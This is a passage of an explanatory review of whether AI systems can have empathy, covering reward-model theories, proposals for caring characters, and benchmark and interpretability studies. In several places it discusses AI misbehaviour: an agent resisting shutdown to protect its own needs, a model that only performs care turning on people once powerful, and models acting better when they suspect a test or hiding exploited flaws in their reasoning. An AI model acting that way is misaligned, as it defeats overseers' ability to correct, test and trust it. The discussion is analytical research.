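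In the corridor, pairs lasted between 2,600 and 2,800 steps on average when the agent had coupling, sight of its partner and a trained decoder. They lasted about 1,150 steps when the decoder was untrained, and between 300 and 370 without coupling. But an agent that responds to expressions could also lower its drive by changing the expression. If it had been able to make a starving partner smile without feeding it, it might have done that instead of fetching food. Adding that option, or a way to leave, would show whether coupling had produced a counterpart of concern or of personal distress.

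The decoding also depends on both agents having the same link between energy and expression. People can partly rely on such a link because they have similar bodies. A machine that runs low on battery doesn't go pale or raise its voice, so it would learn little about our states from its own. It would have to learn about people from evidence about people, as language models already do without a body.

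Developers who made a machine vulnerable in the hope of making it kind could also give it a motive to disobey. At a weight of 0.5, the agent feeds itself first when both agents are low, because eating lowers its drive by about 2.9 and sharing lowers it by only half as much. If shutdown counted as harm to the machine, the same priority on its own needs would give it a reason to resist people who wanted to switch it off.

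An AI may not need to be vulnerable to be kind. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, proposed giving an AI system a drive to maximise others' reward, to counteract any drives that might lead it to put itself first. This targets concern directly. The proposal's weakness is that what people find rewarding may not be good for them. For example, a system that maximised a lonely user's reward might spend hours flattering him.

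### Empathy as a side effect of learning

Developers might not need to add anything if learning produces empathy by default. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that it does. An animal can't try out every situation to see whether it is good or bad, so its brain learns a reward model, which estimates the value of new situations from their resemblance to familiar ones. Storing unrelated concepts for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" would be inefficient, so the two share much of their representation in the brain. Because the reward model has learned that one's own pain is bad, it also rates other people's pain as somewhat bad.

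Suppose, for example, that an agent predicts its reward as *a* + *b* when it is in pain and as *a* when someone else is, where *a* stands for pain in general and *b* for the pain being its own. So far it has experienced only its own pain, with a reward of −10. Both *a* and *b* start at zero and learning adjusts them equally, so each ends at −5. The agent then predicts a reward of −5 when it first sees someone else in pain, although nobody designed it to care.

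Millidge uses this idea to explain both affective sharing and the motivation to help, through two learning systems in the brain that generalise in the same way. He expects perspective-taking to arise separately, because any sufficiently powerful system that predicts the world will learn to model minds, whether or not it has empathy. His theory also predicts that people will empathise most with those who resemble them, and that many mammals will show some empathy. As evidence he cites rats that refuse to press a lever for food when doing so shocks another rat. If he is right, psychopathic people have a general abnormality in reward learning rather than a missing empathy faculty, which would explain why many of them also learn poorly from punishment.

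Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that further learning would remove the effect. A child who loves tofu may expect to like her first piece of feta because the two look alike, but one bite corrects her. Similarly, eating tofu yourself tastes good and fills you up, while watching your friend Ahmed eat it does neither. Each time the brain wrongly predicts a reward from Ahmed's meal, it learns from the error to tell the two situations apart. In the numerical example, the agent sees someone else in pain, expects −5 and gets 0. After enough such cases, it settles on *a* = 0 and *b* = −10 and is indifferent to other people's pain.

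Byrnes accepts that the idea of eating tofu stays partly the same whoever is eating, but he denies that this shared meaning produces lasting motivation without some evolved mechanism to protect it. His preferred theory is that the brain can detect when it is imagining someone else's experience, and then doesn't treat the missing reward as an error.

In the comments on his essay, Millidge agreed that people often do lose empathy through repeated exposure. Where they don't, he suggested, the brain may take the initial response and give it a positive or negative value depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. He thereby conceded most of Byrnes's point, because on this account something beyond ordinary reward learning decides whether a person feels concern or delight at another's misfortune. Another commenter pointed out that the spillover might not produce kindness in the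 first place, since a creature that learns to like chocolate by watching others enjoy it may just want their chocolate.

Byrnes's objection is convincing for an animal that keeps learning all its life, but less so for an AI system, because developers often stop adjusting a model's parameters before they release it. If they stopped early enough in the numerical example, the agent would keep its −5 for other people's pain. But they would be relying on an error that training hadn't yet corrected, and long reinforcement learning gives a system many chances to learn that its own reward is separate from other people's welfare.

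The theory also requires the system to represent people as similar to itself. Millidge is hopeful because AI systems learn so much from human text, but he notes that a program running in a data centre has very different experiences from a person with one body. Some designers therefore want to build in this similarity. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had a learning agent follow a version of the golden rule by applying its own learned values to others. They assumed that some of those values, such as the badness of physical harm, would hold for others too. An agent that likes what others hate would treat them badly even when it follows the rule. Another method, self-other overlap, pushes a model's internal representations of itself and of others closer together.

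Developers using these designs first try to build a counterpart of sharing and hope that concern will follow. But if they have to stop training from correcting the spillover, they are already deciding how much other people's pain should count. They could then train that weight directly, without first making the system confuse other people with itself.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Parental care is probably the clearest example of an evolved mechanism that keeps one creature concerned about another. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI. He expected AI systems to become much more intelligent than people, and doubted that people could keep them submissive. He said a baby and its mother are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling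 a more intelligent one. He admitted he didn't know how to build such instincts.

The proposal targets concern, and its choice of a mother has some support from psychology. Readers in Batson's research felt more concern for an injured child or puppy than for a fellow student, which would make sense if human concern grew out of caring for the helpless. A mother also doesn't need to be hungry herself to feed her hungry baby.

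Fei-Fei Li, another prominent computer scientist, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. A good mother overrules her baby many times a day, but a system that treated a competent adult the same way would be concerned for him without respecting his choices. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive, preferred to build cooperative relationships between people and AI.

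A mother will also usually put her own child ahead of a stranger's, so an AI system with the same instinct might serve its own user at everyone else's expense. If Byrnes is right, lasting concern depends on a specific mechanism, and Hinton has named the result he wants without describing that mechanism.

### Training a caring character

Chatbot developers mostly take a more direct approach. They describe the character they want, then train a pre-trained model to write as that character. They hope the model will remain that character in situations the training didn't cover.

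Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes care part of Claude's character. *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?*, an online essay critical of the approach, quotes Anthropic's hope that Claude has "warmth and care for the humans it interacts with and beyond" and its aim to cultivate "genuine care and ethical motivation" instead of relying mainly on strict rules. The essay notes that both passages are part of a general preference for good values and judgement. "Care" and "ethical motivation" describe concern, while "warmth" could mean concern or only its expression. Training that rewards concern and its expression together may strengthen whichever is easier for a judge to see in a reply, which is usually the wording.

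OpenAI takes a different approach in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It calls the first of these the foundation of its approach.

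Care has a narrower meaning in OpenAI's Model Spec than in the constitution. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it covers attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. Much of this is carefulness. A competent surgeon with no feeling for his patients could follow every professional norm and do reliable work. Only the attention to people's circumstances comes close to concern, and even that could be just perspective-taking.

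Other values in the Spec can partly substitute for concern. A model that minimises harm has to account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions, so other people's welfare should affect its choices. The Spec also values human agency, which limits what the model may do for someone's good. It warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In its example, a user is about to send an angry email, and the model can point out that he may regret it but should leave the decision to him. This answers Li's objection to maternal care better than a simple instruction to be caring would.

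In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Spec with the old one and regretted some of the cuts. OpenAI had removed a section telling models to love humanity, as well as references to kindness, and described this as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. He also thought the Spec had moved further from the constitution's emphasis on character and towards principles for action.

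The dispute is partly about which component the old wording targeted. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version of the spec, lists "warm, empathetic, and helpful" as the model's default conversational style. That is expressed warmth, and a company can remove it without making its models less concerned for people. An instruction to love humanity is more ambiguous. It could make a model weigh the welfare of people outside the conversation or just say affectionate things about humanity. Neither company's document can show which of these its training produces, because both describe aims.

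### Whether a trained character would keep caring

*Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* argues that a trained character will not behave like a caring person once it has much more power. It attributes human empathy to two origins that a language model lacks. These are kin selection, in which evolution favours helping relatives because they share many of the same genes, and the similarity of human brains, which lets us run a rough copy of a friend's distress in our own. A model instead learns to write what a caring character would write. The essay suggests that the resulting goal is most naturally described as working out which character people want and then playing it.

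Its author illustrates the difference with an actor hired to shadow a man whose mother is dying. After a week, the actor's grief looks exactly like the son's. Then a doctor offers to cure the mother for 100,000 dollars. The son pays at once, though it is all the money he has. The actor refuses the same offer because he was only doing a job. The author fears that a powerful AI system would face a similar choice when it no longer depended on people. If it valued only the performance, it might replace us with digital beings that gave it more chances to have warm conversations.

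The analogy assumes that an actor with his own interests is behind the performance. A commenter disputed this, arguing that pre-training produces a system that can continue any text and has no evident goals beneath the characters it writes. When training settles it into a caring character, there may be no separate actor to refuse the doctor. The author can reply that developers also use large amounts of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and long practical tasks, which could give a model goals that the character doesn't share. Whether it does depends on the particular model and can't be determined from the origins of human care.

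The commenter also argued that character traits generalise unusually well. A short description such as "kind" predicts what a person will do in many situations, and a model trained on human writing has learned what such descriptions imply. As evidence, the commenter cited emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. OpenAI had traced this to a shift in the model's character. Training a model on narrow examples of kindness might affect its behaviour just as widely. But the same finding is a reason for caution, because a character that a little training can change may not be a stable basis for safety.

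The objection's appeal to kin selection is weaker than it first appears. Another respondent pointed out that hunter-gatherers lived in groups of 50 to 100 people, most of them only distantly related, and that people readily cooperate with non-relatives. The author answered that the capacity could have begun among relatives and widened later. That is plausible, but then human concern already extends far beyond the conditions that first produced it, which, according to the essay, a machine's concern won't do. Shared brain structure doesn't settle the matter either, because if Batson is right, people can be concerned for others without copying their feelings.

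The stronger part of the objection is about what training rewards. Sometimes helping a person means doing something they can't understand and will resent. An owner who cares about a frightened pet takes it to the vet anyway, but rewarding a model for *appearing* caring gives it no incentive to do the equivalent. A commenter replied that parents do this for their children all the time, so human text is full of examples. Those examples teach a model what a caring parent would do, but they won't make it act that way if judges later mark down every reply that upsets the user. Developers could reduce the problem by basing some of the reward on how people fared and less on how they felt about the conversation.

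The author doubts that anyone can test the most important case, in which a system could take over the world. Several commenters thought smaller tests would still be informative, such as an elaborate game world where an agent has great power over the other characters. It would be a surprising coincidence if a trained character first failed at exactly the level of ability where failure became catastrophic. But current models often suspect they are being tested, especially when offered an unusual chance to misuse power, and a model that only plays a caring character has a strong reason to play it well when it suspects a test.

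## Tests of what language models say and choose

Developers can train a model towards a caring character, but they have to test the finished model to learn what character it has. Many researchers have started with tests that psychologists use on people.

### Questionnaires written for people

Between June and November 2024, Williams and Rosman gave 11 language models four such tests (*Heartificial Intelligence*, 2025). Three measured perspective-taking. In the first, the models had to explain why a character in a short story said something misleading, such as a white lie or a double bluff. In the second, they had to choose the emotion that a situation would cause. In the third, the three models that could process images had to name emotions from photographs of eyes. The fourth test, the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, measured affective empathy. It asks people how often statements about their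 responses to others apply to them, and the researchers told the models to answer as if rating their own emotional experiences.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on the stories. Williams and Rosman's report that these models outperformed humans is based on a comparison with children, and the best group, British eight-year-olds, averaged 2.51 out of 4. On the situations, GPT-4o chose the right emotion 80 per cent of the time, the other two models did so 71 and 73 per cent of the time, and psychology students did so 71 per cent of the time. On the questionnaire, the three models scored between 12 and 14, while undergraduates scored about 45.

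This looks like the fraudster's profile, but the questionnaire scores are doubtful. The questionnaire has 16 statements worth up to 4 points each, and half of them describe indifference, so answering "never" to those earns full marks. Someone who answered "never" to everything would score 32, yet five of the 11 models scored 0. Under the usual scoring, a model could get 0 only by claiming to be always indifferent and never moved. More likely, the researchers counted refusals as zero or added up the answers without reversing the scores for the negative statements.

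Even with correct scoring, the questionnaire would measure how a model has learned to describe itself. A person who reports being upset by others' misfortunes is usually trying to describe something they have noticed in themselves, whereas a language model gives whatever answer its training has made likely, and developers train models in what to say about themselves. Training a model to deny having feelings will lower its score, and training it to sound sensitive will raise it, but neither has to change how the model treats a frightened patient. The wording of the test also affects the answers. HackerNoon's *Testing the Depths of AI Empathy Q1 2024 Benchmarks*, a practitioner's post, reported that almost all models refused questions about their feelings unless the tester prompted them specially.

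*Can Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive and Affective Empathy as Humans?* gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 two empathy questionnaires, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index and the Basic Empathy Scale, and examined the pattern of their answers as well as their scores. When many people fill in an empathy questionnaire, those who agree with one statement about perspective-taking tend to agree with the others, and statements about feelings form a separate cluster. GPT-4's answers formed the same clusters, although it scored lower than people on both kinds of empathy. Llama 3's answers did not form them.

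GPT-4's clusters may be evidence of perspective-taking, and they don't show that it has two separate kinds of empathy. Researchers need many respondents to find clusters, and the paper discusses how to prompt a model to simulate a varied group of participants. A novelist could similarly reproduce the human pattern by filling in the questionnaire for a hundred of her characters, which would show only that she understands people.

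Other tests produce different rankings. *Assessing Empathy Capability in Large Language Models* used a scale based on conversational scenarios and reported, in its subtitle, "Superior and Balanced Empathy Compared to Humans". This need not contradict Williams and Rosman, because a model that denies having feelings may still handle a sad conversation better than most people.

In *Evaluating AI Alignment Using Adapted Clinical Empathy Assessments* (NeurIPS 2025), Feilbach proposed adapting a test that clinicians use to identify antisocial tendencies, and reported that early experiments point to a scalable and repeatable measure. But a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Clinicians can use such a test because people's answers are linked to their conduct, and researchers would have to establish that link again for language models. The link can be weak even in people, as the ReSource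 participants' self-descriptions showed.

### What current models can work out about minds

Tests of perspective-taking have right answers, so they depend less on how a model describes itself. The best-known one is the false-belief test. For example, Sally leaves a sandwich on a table and goes out, Anne moves it under the couch, and the model has to say where Sally will look for it. In the experiments in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1 answered every version of this test correctly, including versions about what one character thinks another believes.

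Researchers make the test harder by nesting more beliefs, such as by asking where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that many such questions are easier than they look. They take each shorter form of the question, find the latest event that settles its answer, and count the different events. They call this count the question's effective order.

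Suppose Amy and Ben together watch someone put a cake in the fridge, and Amy later moves it to a cupboard while Ben is out. Amy's belief about where the cake is depends on the second event, and her belief about where Ben thinks it is depends on the first, so the effective order is two. If Ben had watched Amy move the cake, both beliefs would depend on that one event, and the effective order would be one. Of the 120 questions with four nested beliefs in Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark, only 3 had an effective order of four, and 89 had an effective order of two or less.

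You and colleagues then wrote questions that needed a separate event for every belief. Without special prompting, four recent models averaged 73.5 per cent correct with one belief and 20.0 per cent with four. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did best, though its score fell from 92.0 to 32.5 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5 to 16.0 per cent. In a small pilot, people who could not reread the stories got 6.7 per cent right with four beliefs, so failing these questions does not distinguish models from people.

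The models did much better when they had less to combine. In a study by You and colleagues, each model recorded who witnessed an event and who knew about it, and an ordinary program then worked out the nested beliefs from those records. Average accuracy across all levels was 76.6 per cent, compared with 55.2 per cent when the models reasoned step by step. The models apparently take in most of the relevant information but lose track of it when they have to combine it.

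These failures offer little protection against manipulation. The fraudster needed to know what an old man feared and what his son hadn't yet heard, which takes one or two steps of reasoning. Longer chains of reasoning matter more in negotiations where several parties hide things from one another.

### Whether the tests measure perspective-taking

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that researchers disagree about these results partly because they apply different standards. Some credit a model with theory of mind if its answers match people's. Others also require the model to reach those answers by the kind of computation people use. For example, a machine that looks up every product in a table gives correct answers without multiplying. Hu and colleagues also consider the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises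 its reflection by touching a mark on its own face. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass this test without recognising its reflection.

Sceptics look for shortcuts of this kind by changing a familiar story slightly. In one altered story by de Haan and colleagues, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin then moves it onto a suitcase. Claude identified this as a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is in plain view, so Adu would see it when he came back in. GPT-5, R1 and Grok 3 mini also got this story wrong.

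One explanation is that the models repeated the memorised answer to a famous puzzle. De Haan and colleagues think it more likely that the models could not picture the room, because memorisation would not explain why they did so well on most of the other altered stories. Hu and colleagues warn that altered stories in general can test general reasoning as much as reasoning about minds. They also warn that developers may train later models on published test items, after which a correct answer is weak evidence of the underlying skill.

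Some safety questions depend on whether answers match. A sales assistant that reliably predicts which customers will sign can exploit them whatever computation it uses. The computation matters more when asking whether the skill will work in an unfamiliar situation, or whether developers could remove it without damaging anything else.

### Knowing what someone believes and using it

A model can also correctly answer a question about what someone believes and then fail to apply that answer. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps has mould in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers,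 so guessing would score 50 per cent.

Most of the larger models that Gu and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, were more than 95 per cent accurate about what characters knew. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were all at least 30 percentage points less accurate at predicting what the characters would do. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, did better on these predictions, at 84.1 per cent.

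Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the same gap in three small models. Llama-3.1-8B correctly judged what characters knew in 99.4 per cent of cases, but what they would do in only 28.9 per cent. A score so far below 50 per cent can't come from guessing, so the model was probably predicting what someone who knew about the mould would do. OpenAI's small open model GPT-oss-20B correctly judged the characters' behaviour in only 3.1 per cent of cases.

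Reminding Llama what the character knew raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2 per cent, so it failed largely because it didn't use what it could already work out. Worked examples raised that accuracy to 66.0 per cent but lowered its accuracy on whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. These small models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the size of the gap may be different in those.

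The gap resembles the one between ability and habit in the prisoners whom Drayton and colleagues tested. It also complicates any test of concern. An AI sales assistant might sell a faulty heater to a customer who doesn't know about the fault. If asked, the assistant would say that she doesn't know, but while selling, it acts as if she had accepted the fault, so it could harm her even if it gave her welfare great weight.

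It would be safer to ask a second copy of the model, in a separate conversation, how she will fare, because asking the assistant before the sale is itself a reminder and might change its choice. The sale can then be run both with and without the reminder. If the reminder stops the sale, the assistant had some concern that it was failing to apply. If the model still sells and correctly predicts the harm, a lack of concern is the more likely explanation.

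### Choices that cost the model something

Empathy-in-Action, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether a model will help someone when helping competes with a task, rather than whether it can write a sympathetic sentence. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) describes the benchmark's five scenarios as games in which the model has a goal, such as scoring points, and meets someone in need. The scenarios are Food Delivery, The Listener, The Maze, The Protector and The Duel. In The Protector, the model's goal is to collect coins, and it meets someone who is being harassed. The Listener involves a suicidal person. Cadile counts a choice as empathic if the model turns away from its goal to meet the need, even at the expense of the goal.

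The idea resembles Leiberg and colleagues' treasure hunt, in which a player could use a scarce key to free someone else. In both, a kind remark does not change the other person's situation, so the game can distinguish concern from expressed warmth if researchers score the player's moves.

Cadile used the scenarios mainly to build a probe for empathy, and scored written replies instead of moves in the games. Without any intervention, Qwen2.5-7B's replies were more empathic than those of Phi-3-mini and Dolphin (a version of Llama without safety training), but all three models showed a good deal of empathy in their replies to the suicidal person. Cadile takes this as a sign that the empathy doesn't depend on safety training. The empathy may also have little to do with a general weight on people's welfare, because people have written a great deal of advice on what to say to someone who is suicidal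 and much less on what to do about harassment in a coin-collecting game.

*EmpathyAgent* (2025) separates words from actions more directly. A model watches a video of a person in some difficulty, reads about their background, and picks actions for a robot from a fixed list. It must also say something to the person, even if it chooses no action. A tester can then see whether the model consoles a man with a heavy box without having the robot lift it. However, the model can infer from the list that the robot should help, and the robot gives up nothing by helping. The Protector is a better test of unprompted help if the assignment mentions only the coins.

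*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) criticises two-player games because they mostly measure cooperation, which a selfish player may also choose if it expects to benefit later. It puts agents into simulated societies where the interests of the individual and the group conflict, and defines altruism as accepting a personal loss for the collective good. This definition excludes cooperation that benefits the agent. It also changes what researchers are measuring, because an agent that sacrifices its own interests for the group may still be indifferent to any particular member.

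A concern analogue might also apply to some individuals and not others. *MORU a benchmark for generalized moral compassion* covers cases involving vulnerable people, digital minds and aliens where the right answer is uncertain. Its makers, who also work on training models to be kinder to animals, want to know whether compassion learned in one area spreads to others. A model that learned compassion from texts about pigs might extend it to dogs but not to people. Researchers who test only how a model treats chatbot users would miss such gaps.

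### Estimating λ from choices

The simplest test of giving is the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other must accept the result. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) tells a model that it is a decision maker paired with another player and asks how much of 100 dollars it will give. The answer does not directly measure λ, the weight on the other person's welfare.

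If every dollar counts equally, giving *x* dollars is worth (100 − *x*) + λ*x* under the formula used for the sales assistant. The best gift is then nothing if λ is below 1 and the whole 100 dollars if λ is above 1. A gift of 20 dollars is never the single best choice. To explain why a model would prefer it, researchers have to assume that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, and their estimate of λ then depends on how quickly they think the value falls. If the value of money rises with its logarithm, a gift of 20 dollars implies that λ is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. If the value rises with the square root, the same gift implies that λ is the square root of 0.25, or 0.5.

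A better method is to vary how many points the model loses by helping and find the loss at which it no longer helps. Suppose a model is delivering food for points and passes an injured cyclist. Helping her is worth 50 points on the same scale, and the delay would lose the model *c* points. The model should stop to help whenever 50λ is greater than *c*. If it stops when it would lose 20 points but rides on when it would lose 25, λ is between 20 ÷ 50 and 25 ÷ 50, or between 0.4 and 0.5.

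That calculation assumes that the model correctly estimates how badly the cyclist is hurt. If it estimates that its help is worth only 25 points to her, the same choices imply a λ between 0.8 and 1. Researchers therefore need the model's estimate of how much its help benefits her, as well as its choices. The scale is also arbitrary, since nobody can say how many delivery points a broken leg is worth. The estimate of λ is more useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same choices, because the arbitrary scale then affects both equally.

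Changing how much the other player receives per dollar given can also distinguish concern from a preference for equal payoffs. A model that wanted only equal payoffs would give 50 of its 100 dollars in the ordinary game. If the experimenter tripled every gift, it would give only 25, because both players would then have 75. A model that cared about the other player would have a reason to give more than before, since each dollar it gave would bring the other player three.

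Even a careful estimate may not describe a stable trait. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models divided sums of 5 to 15 dollars, and those that reasoned before answering gave more when the researchers had induced sadness. Models that did not reason first responded less consistently. If a sad passage earlier in a conversation can change how much a model gives, researchers need to test the model in many contexts and report the spread of results as well as the average.

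Another difficulty is that the model may have nothing at stake. A model that gives away 50 imaginary dollars loses nothing it could have spent, so its gift may be no more of a sacrifice than writing a kind sentence. Training leads most models to complete the tasks people set, so giving up an assigned goal is a more realistic sacrifice than giving up money. But a model that keeps working on its goal may be obeying an instruction rather than putting itself first.

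### Warm wording, obedience and recognised tests

Kind wording can mislead the people who score a test. Williams and Rosman cite a study in which readers, who saw only the text, rated a language model's answers to medical questions as more empathic than doctors' answers. To address this problem, *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) gives each reply separate scores for how well it meets the user's goal and how much sympathy has replaced substance.

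The benchmark also includes cases where the user needs sympathy. In one, a user whose colleague has taken credit for her idea says she wants someone to listen and doesn't want advice. A reply that acknowledges her anger gets full marks, and one that offers a plan for dealing with the colleague fails. Without such cases, the scoring might penalize every warm reply as hollow. But meeting a user's stated goal isn't the same as concern either, because an obedient model without concern would do it just as well.

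Following instructions can make a model appear either more or less concerned for others. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* also includes versions of its dictator game that describe the model as a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. A model that gave more when described as generous might only be doing what the word suggests. Similarly, Cadile's prompts told a model either to put compassion before efficiency or to treat everything in the scenario as a variable to optimise. In the coin game, where the instructions favour collecting coins, a model that ignores the victim may be indifferent to him or may be deferring to whoever set the task.

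One way to separate the two is to keep the instructions fixed and vary how much the other person needs help. An indifferent model that only followed the wording would be equally likely to ride past a cyclist with a broken leg and one with a flat tyre. A model with λ above zero would become more likely to stop as the injury got worse. This test isn't conclusive, because an obedient model that was good at perspective-taking might infer that its employer would want it to stop for a serious injury. The test therefore needs some cases in which the employer plainly would not want it to stop.

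A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. De Haan and colleagues saw models name the false-belief test while reasoning about it. This may have made the answer worse in the flower story, but in a test of concern it could make the results look better. A maze full of coins with a crying stranger in it is easy to recognise as a test. Researchers also can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test, since written reasoning often leaves out what influenced an answer. De Haan and colleagues cite work in which models that exploited a flaw in a task seldom mentioned doing so in their reasoning.

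Researchers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by putting the choice inside routine work. For example, a model processing a thousand invoices might find that a pensioner has paid twice, and that refunding her would put it behind on its target. Presenting the same choice as an obvious moral test would show whether the model behaves better when the purpose is clear. If it does, the obvious test is a poor guide to how it will behave in routine work. If it behaves equally well in both, either its concern is robust or it recognised the invoice task as a test too.

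## Attempts to isolate perspective-taking inside language models

Developers who wanted to limit a chatbot's understanding of people would have to change a network that had already learned from human writing. If perspective-taking depended on parts of the network that did little else, they could disable those parts, and the model could still translate, write programs and answer factual questions. Researchers have looked for such parts in open models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

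### Changing a tiny share of the parameters

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched for the parameters that matter most for false-belief stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She doesn't look inside, and the model has to complete a sentence about what she thinks is in the bag. For each parameter *θ*, the researchers averaged (∂*L*/∂*θ*)² over many such stories, where *L* measures how badly the model predicts the correct last word. A high average means that a small change to the parameter would probably affect the model's answers a lot.

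Many of these parameters also matter for language in general, so the researchers repeated the calculation on ordinary web text and excluded from their selection any parameter that scored high there too. They then replaced the value of each remaining parameter with the average of the unselected parameters in the same part of the network.

Changing as little as 0.001 per cent of the parameters was enough to impair performance. Across 14 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, scores on the stories and their control versions fell by about 12 percentage points on average. Llama 3 8B, for example, fell from 61.7 to 49.0 per cent. Random changes had no such effect. But Wu and colleagues tried 25 settings for each model, from 0.0002 to 0.005 per cent, and reported the most damaging one, so their results overstate the typical drop.

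The damage also extended to true beliefs. In the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B, accuracy on stories like Sam's rose from 87.5 to 96.0 per cent, but accuracy on versions in which she knew the truth fell from 89.5 to 66.5 per cent. The altered model apparently became more likely to attribute false beliefs to people, whether or not they held them.

The changes also weakened other abilities that the researchers had tried to preserve. Most of the altered models predicted ordinary text only slightly worse than before, but they had trouble repeating a passage word for word, and most scored lower on a broad set of exam questions. Wu and colleagues traced this to the way the models keep track of word order. A model compares a list of numbers for the current word with lists for earlier words to determine which earlier words to attend to. Most current models rotate these lists by an angle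 that depends on each word's position, so the comparison reflects how far apart the words are. The selected parameters helped produce the parts of these lists that carry most of the information about distance.

Models also tend to direct spare attention to the first item in a text, where it does little harm. After the change, some of that attention went elsewhere. One part of Llama 3 8B that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas. In Jamba, which doesn't use the rotation method, the same procedure found no parameters that lowered the score when changed, and the score rose slightly.

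In a news release from Stevens Institute of Technology, one of the researchers, Denghui Zhang, suggested that models use these patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". The results also fit a simpler reading. A model that has lost track of word order would struggle to follow a story about Sam, whether or not those patterns are what it uses to work out Sam's beliefs. Similarly, a nurse who was losing her hearing would misread her patients even if she understood people as well as before.

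### Disabling the units that respond to stories about minds

Neuroscientists find brain areas involved in perspective-taking by comparing activity during stories about a person with a false belief and stories about an out-of-date photograph or map. Both kinds require the reader to keep two versions of the facts apart, but only the first requires thinking about someone's mind. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied this method to 11 language models, with ten stories of each kind. They picked out the 1 per cent of units (single numbers in a layer's output) that responded most strongly in this comparison, set them to zero and tested the models again.

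Disabling the units chosen with the belief stories lowered theory-of-mind scores no more than disabling random units or the least responsive ones. Disabling units chosen for their response to hard arithmetic lowered the scores more. Either the method failed to find the right units, or there were none.

Ten stories is a small sample. A later study, *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026), used 1,400 test items that GPT-5 wrote, modelled on brain-imaging experiments. In one item, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns her offer into 1 euro and Ben angrily rejects it. One version asks what Ben believes about Nora, and the control version asks how much money he ends up with. Both versions use the same story, so any difference in the model's activity should come from processing Ben's mental state.

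The researchers wanted to know whether theory of mind relies on some of the same components as understanding implied meaning, such as irony and hints. Across 48 models, scores on the two abilities were correlated (r = 0.68), and a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its grasp of implied meaning better than its general language score did. In 20 of the models, the researchers disabled up to 1 per cent of units, chosen for their response to theory-of-mind questions. As a control, they disabled an equal number of the units that responded least.

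Disabling the chosen units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 (95 per cent interval 0.14 to 0.35) and understanding of implied meaning by 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39). If these figures are in log-odds, as is usual for this kind of analysis, a model that answered 70 per cent of theory-of-mind questions correctly would drop to about 64.5 per cent.

The control makes this result less impressive. Disabling the chosen units did only 0.06 more damage to theory of mind than disabling the least responsive ones (0.02 to 0.11), and 0.07 more to implied meaning (0.02 to 0.12). About three quarters of the damage would therefore have occurred if the researchers had disabled the least responsive units instead, and the model in the example would still have dropped to about 65.9 per cent.

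Tsvilodub and colleagues found no clear loss on tests of grammar and simple inference, but the estimate was too imprecise to establish that these abilities survived better (0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.35). The results did not support their prediction that implied meaning would suffer more than general language. Disabling the units did about as much harm to keeping track of where objects are, a task that involves no minds. The evidence that theory of mind and implied meaning share parts is therefore suggestive, and the shared part may be a general ability to keep track of things.

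If perspective-taking and understanding implied meaning share parts of a model, limiting a chatbot's perspective-taking would also make it take people too literally. A patient who says he doesn't want to be a bother may be asking for help. A model that missed this would be less able to exploit him, but also to help him.

### False beliefs, old photographs and copied lists

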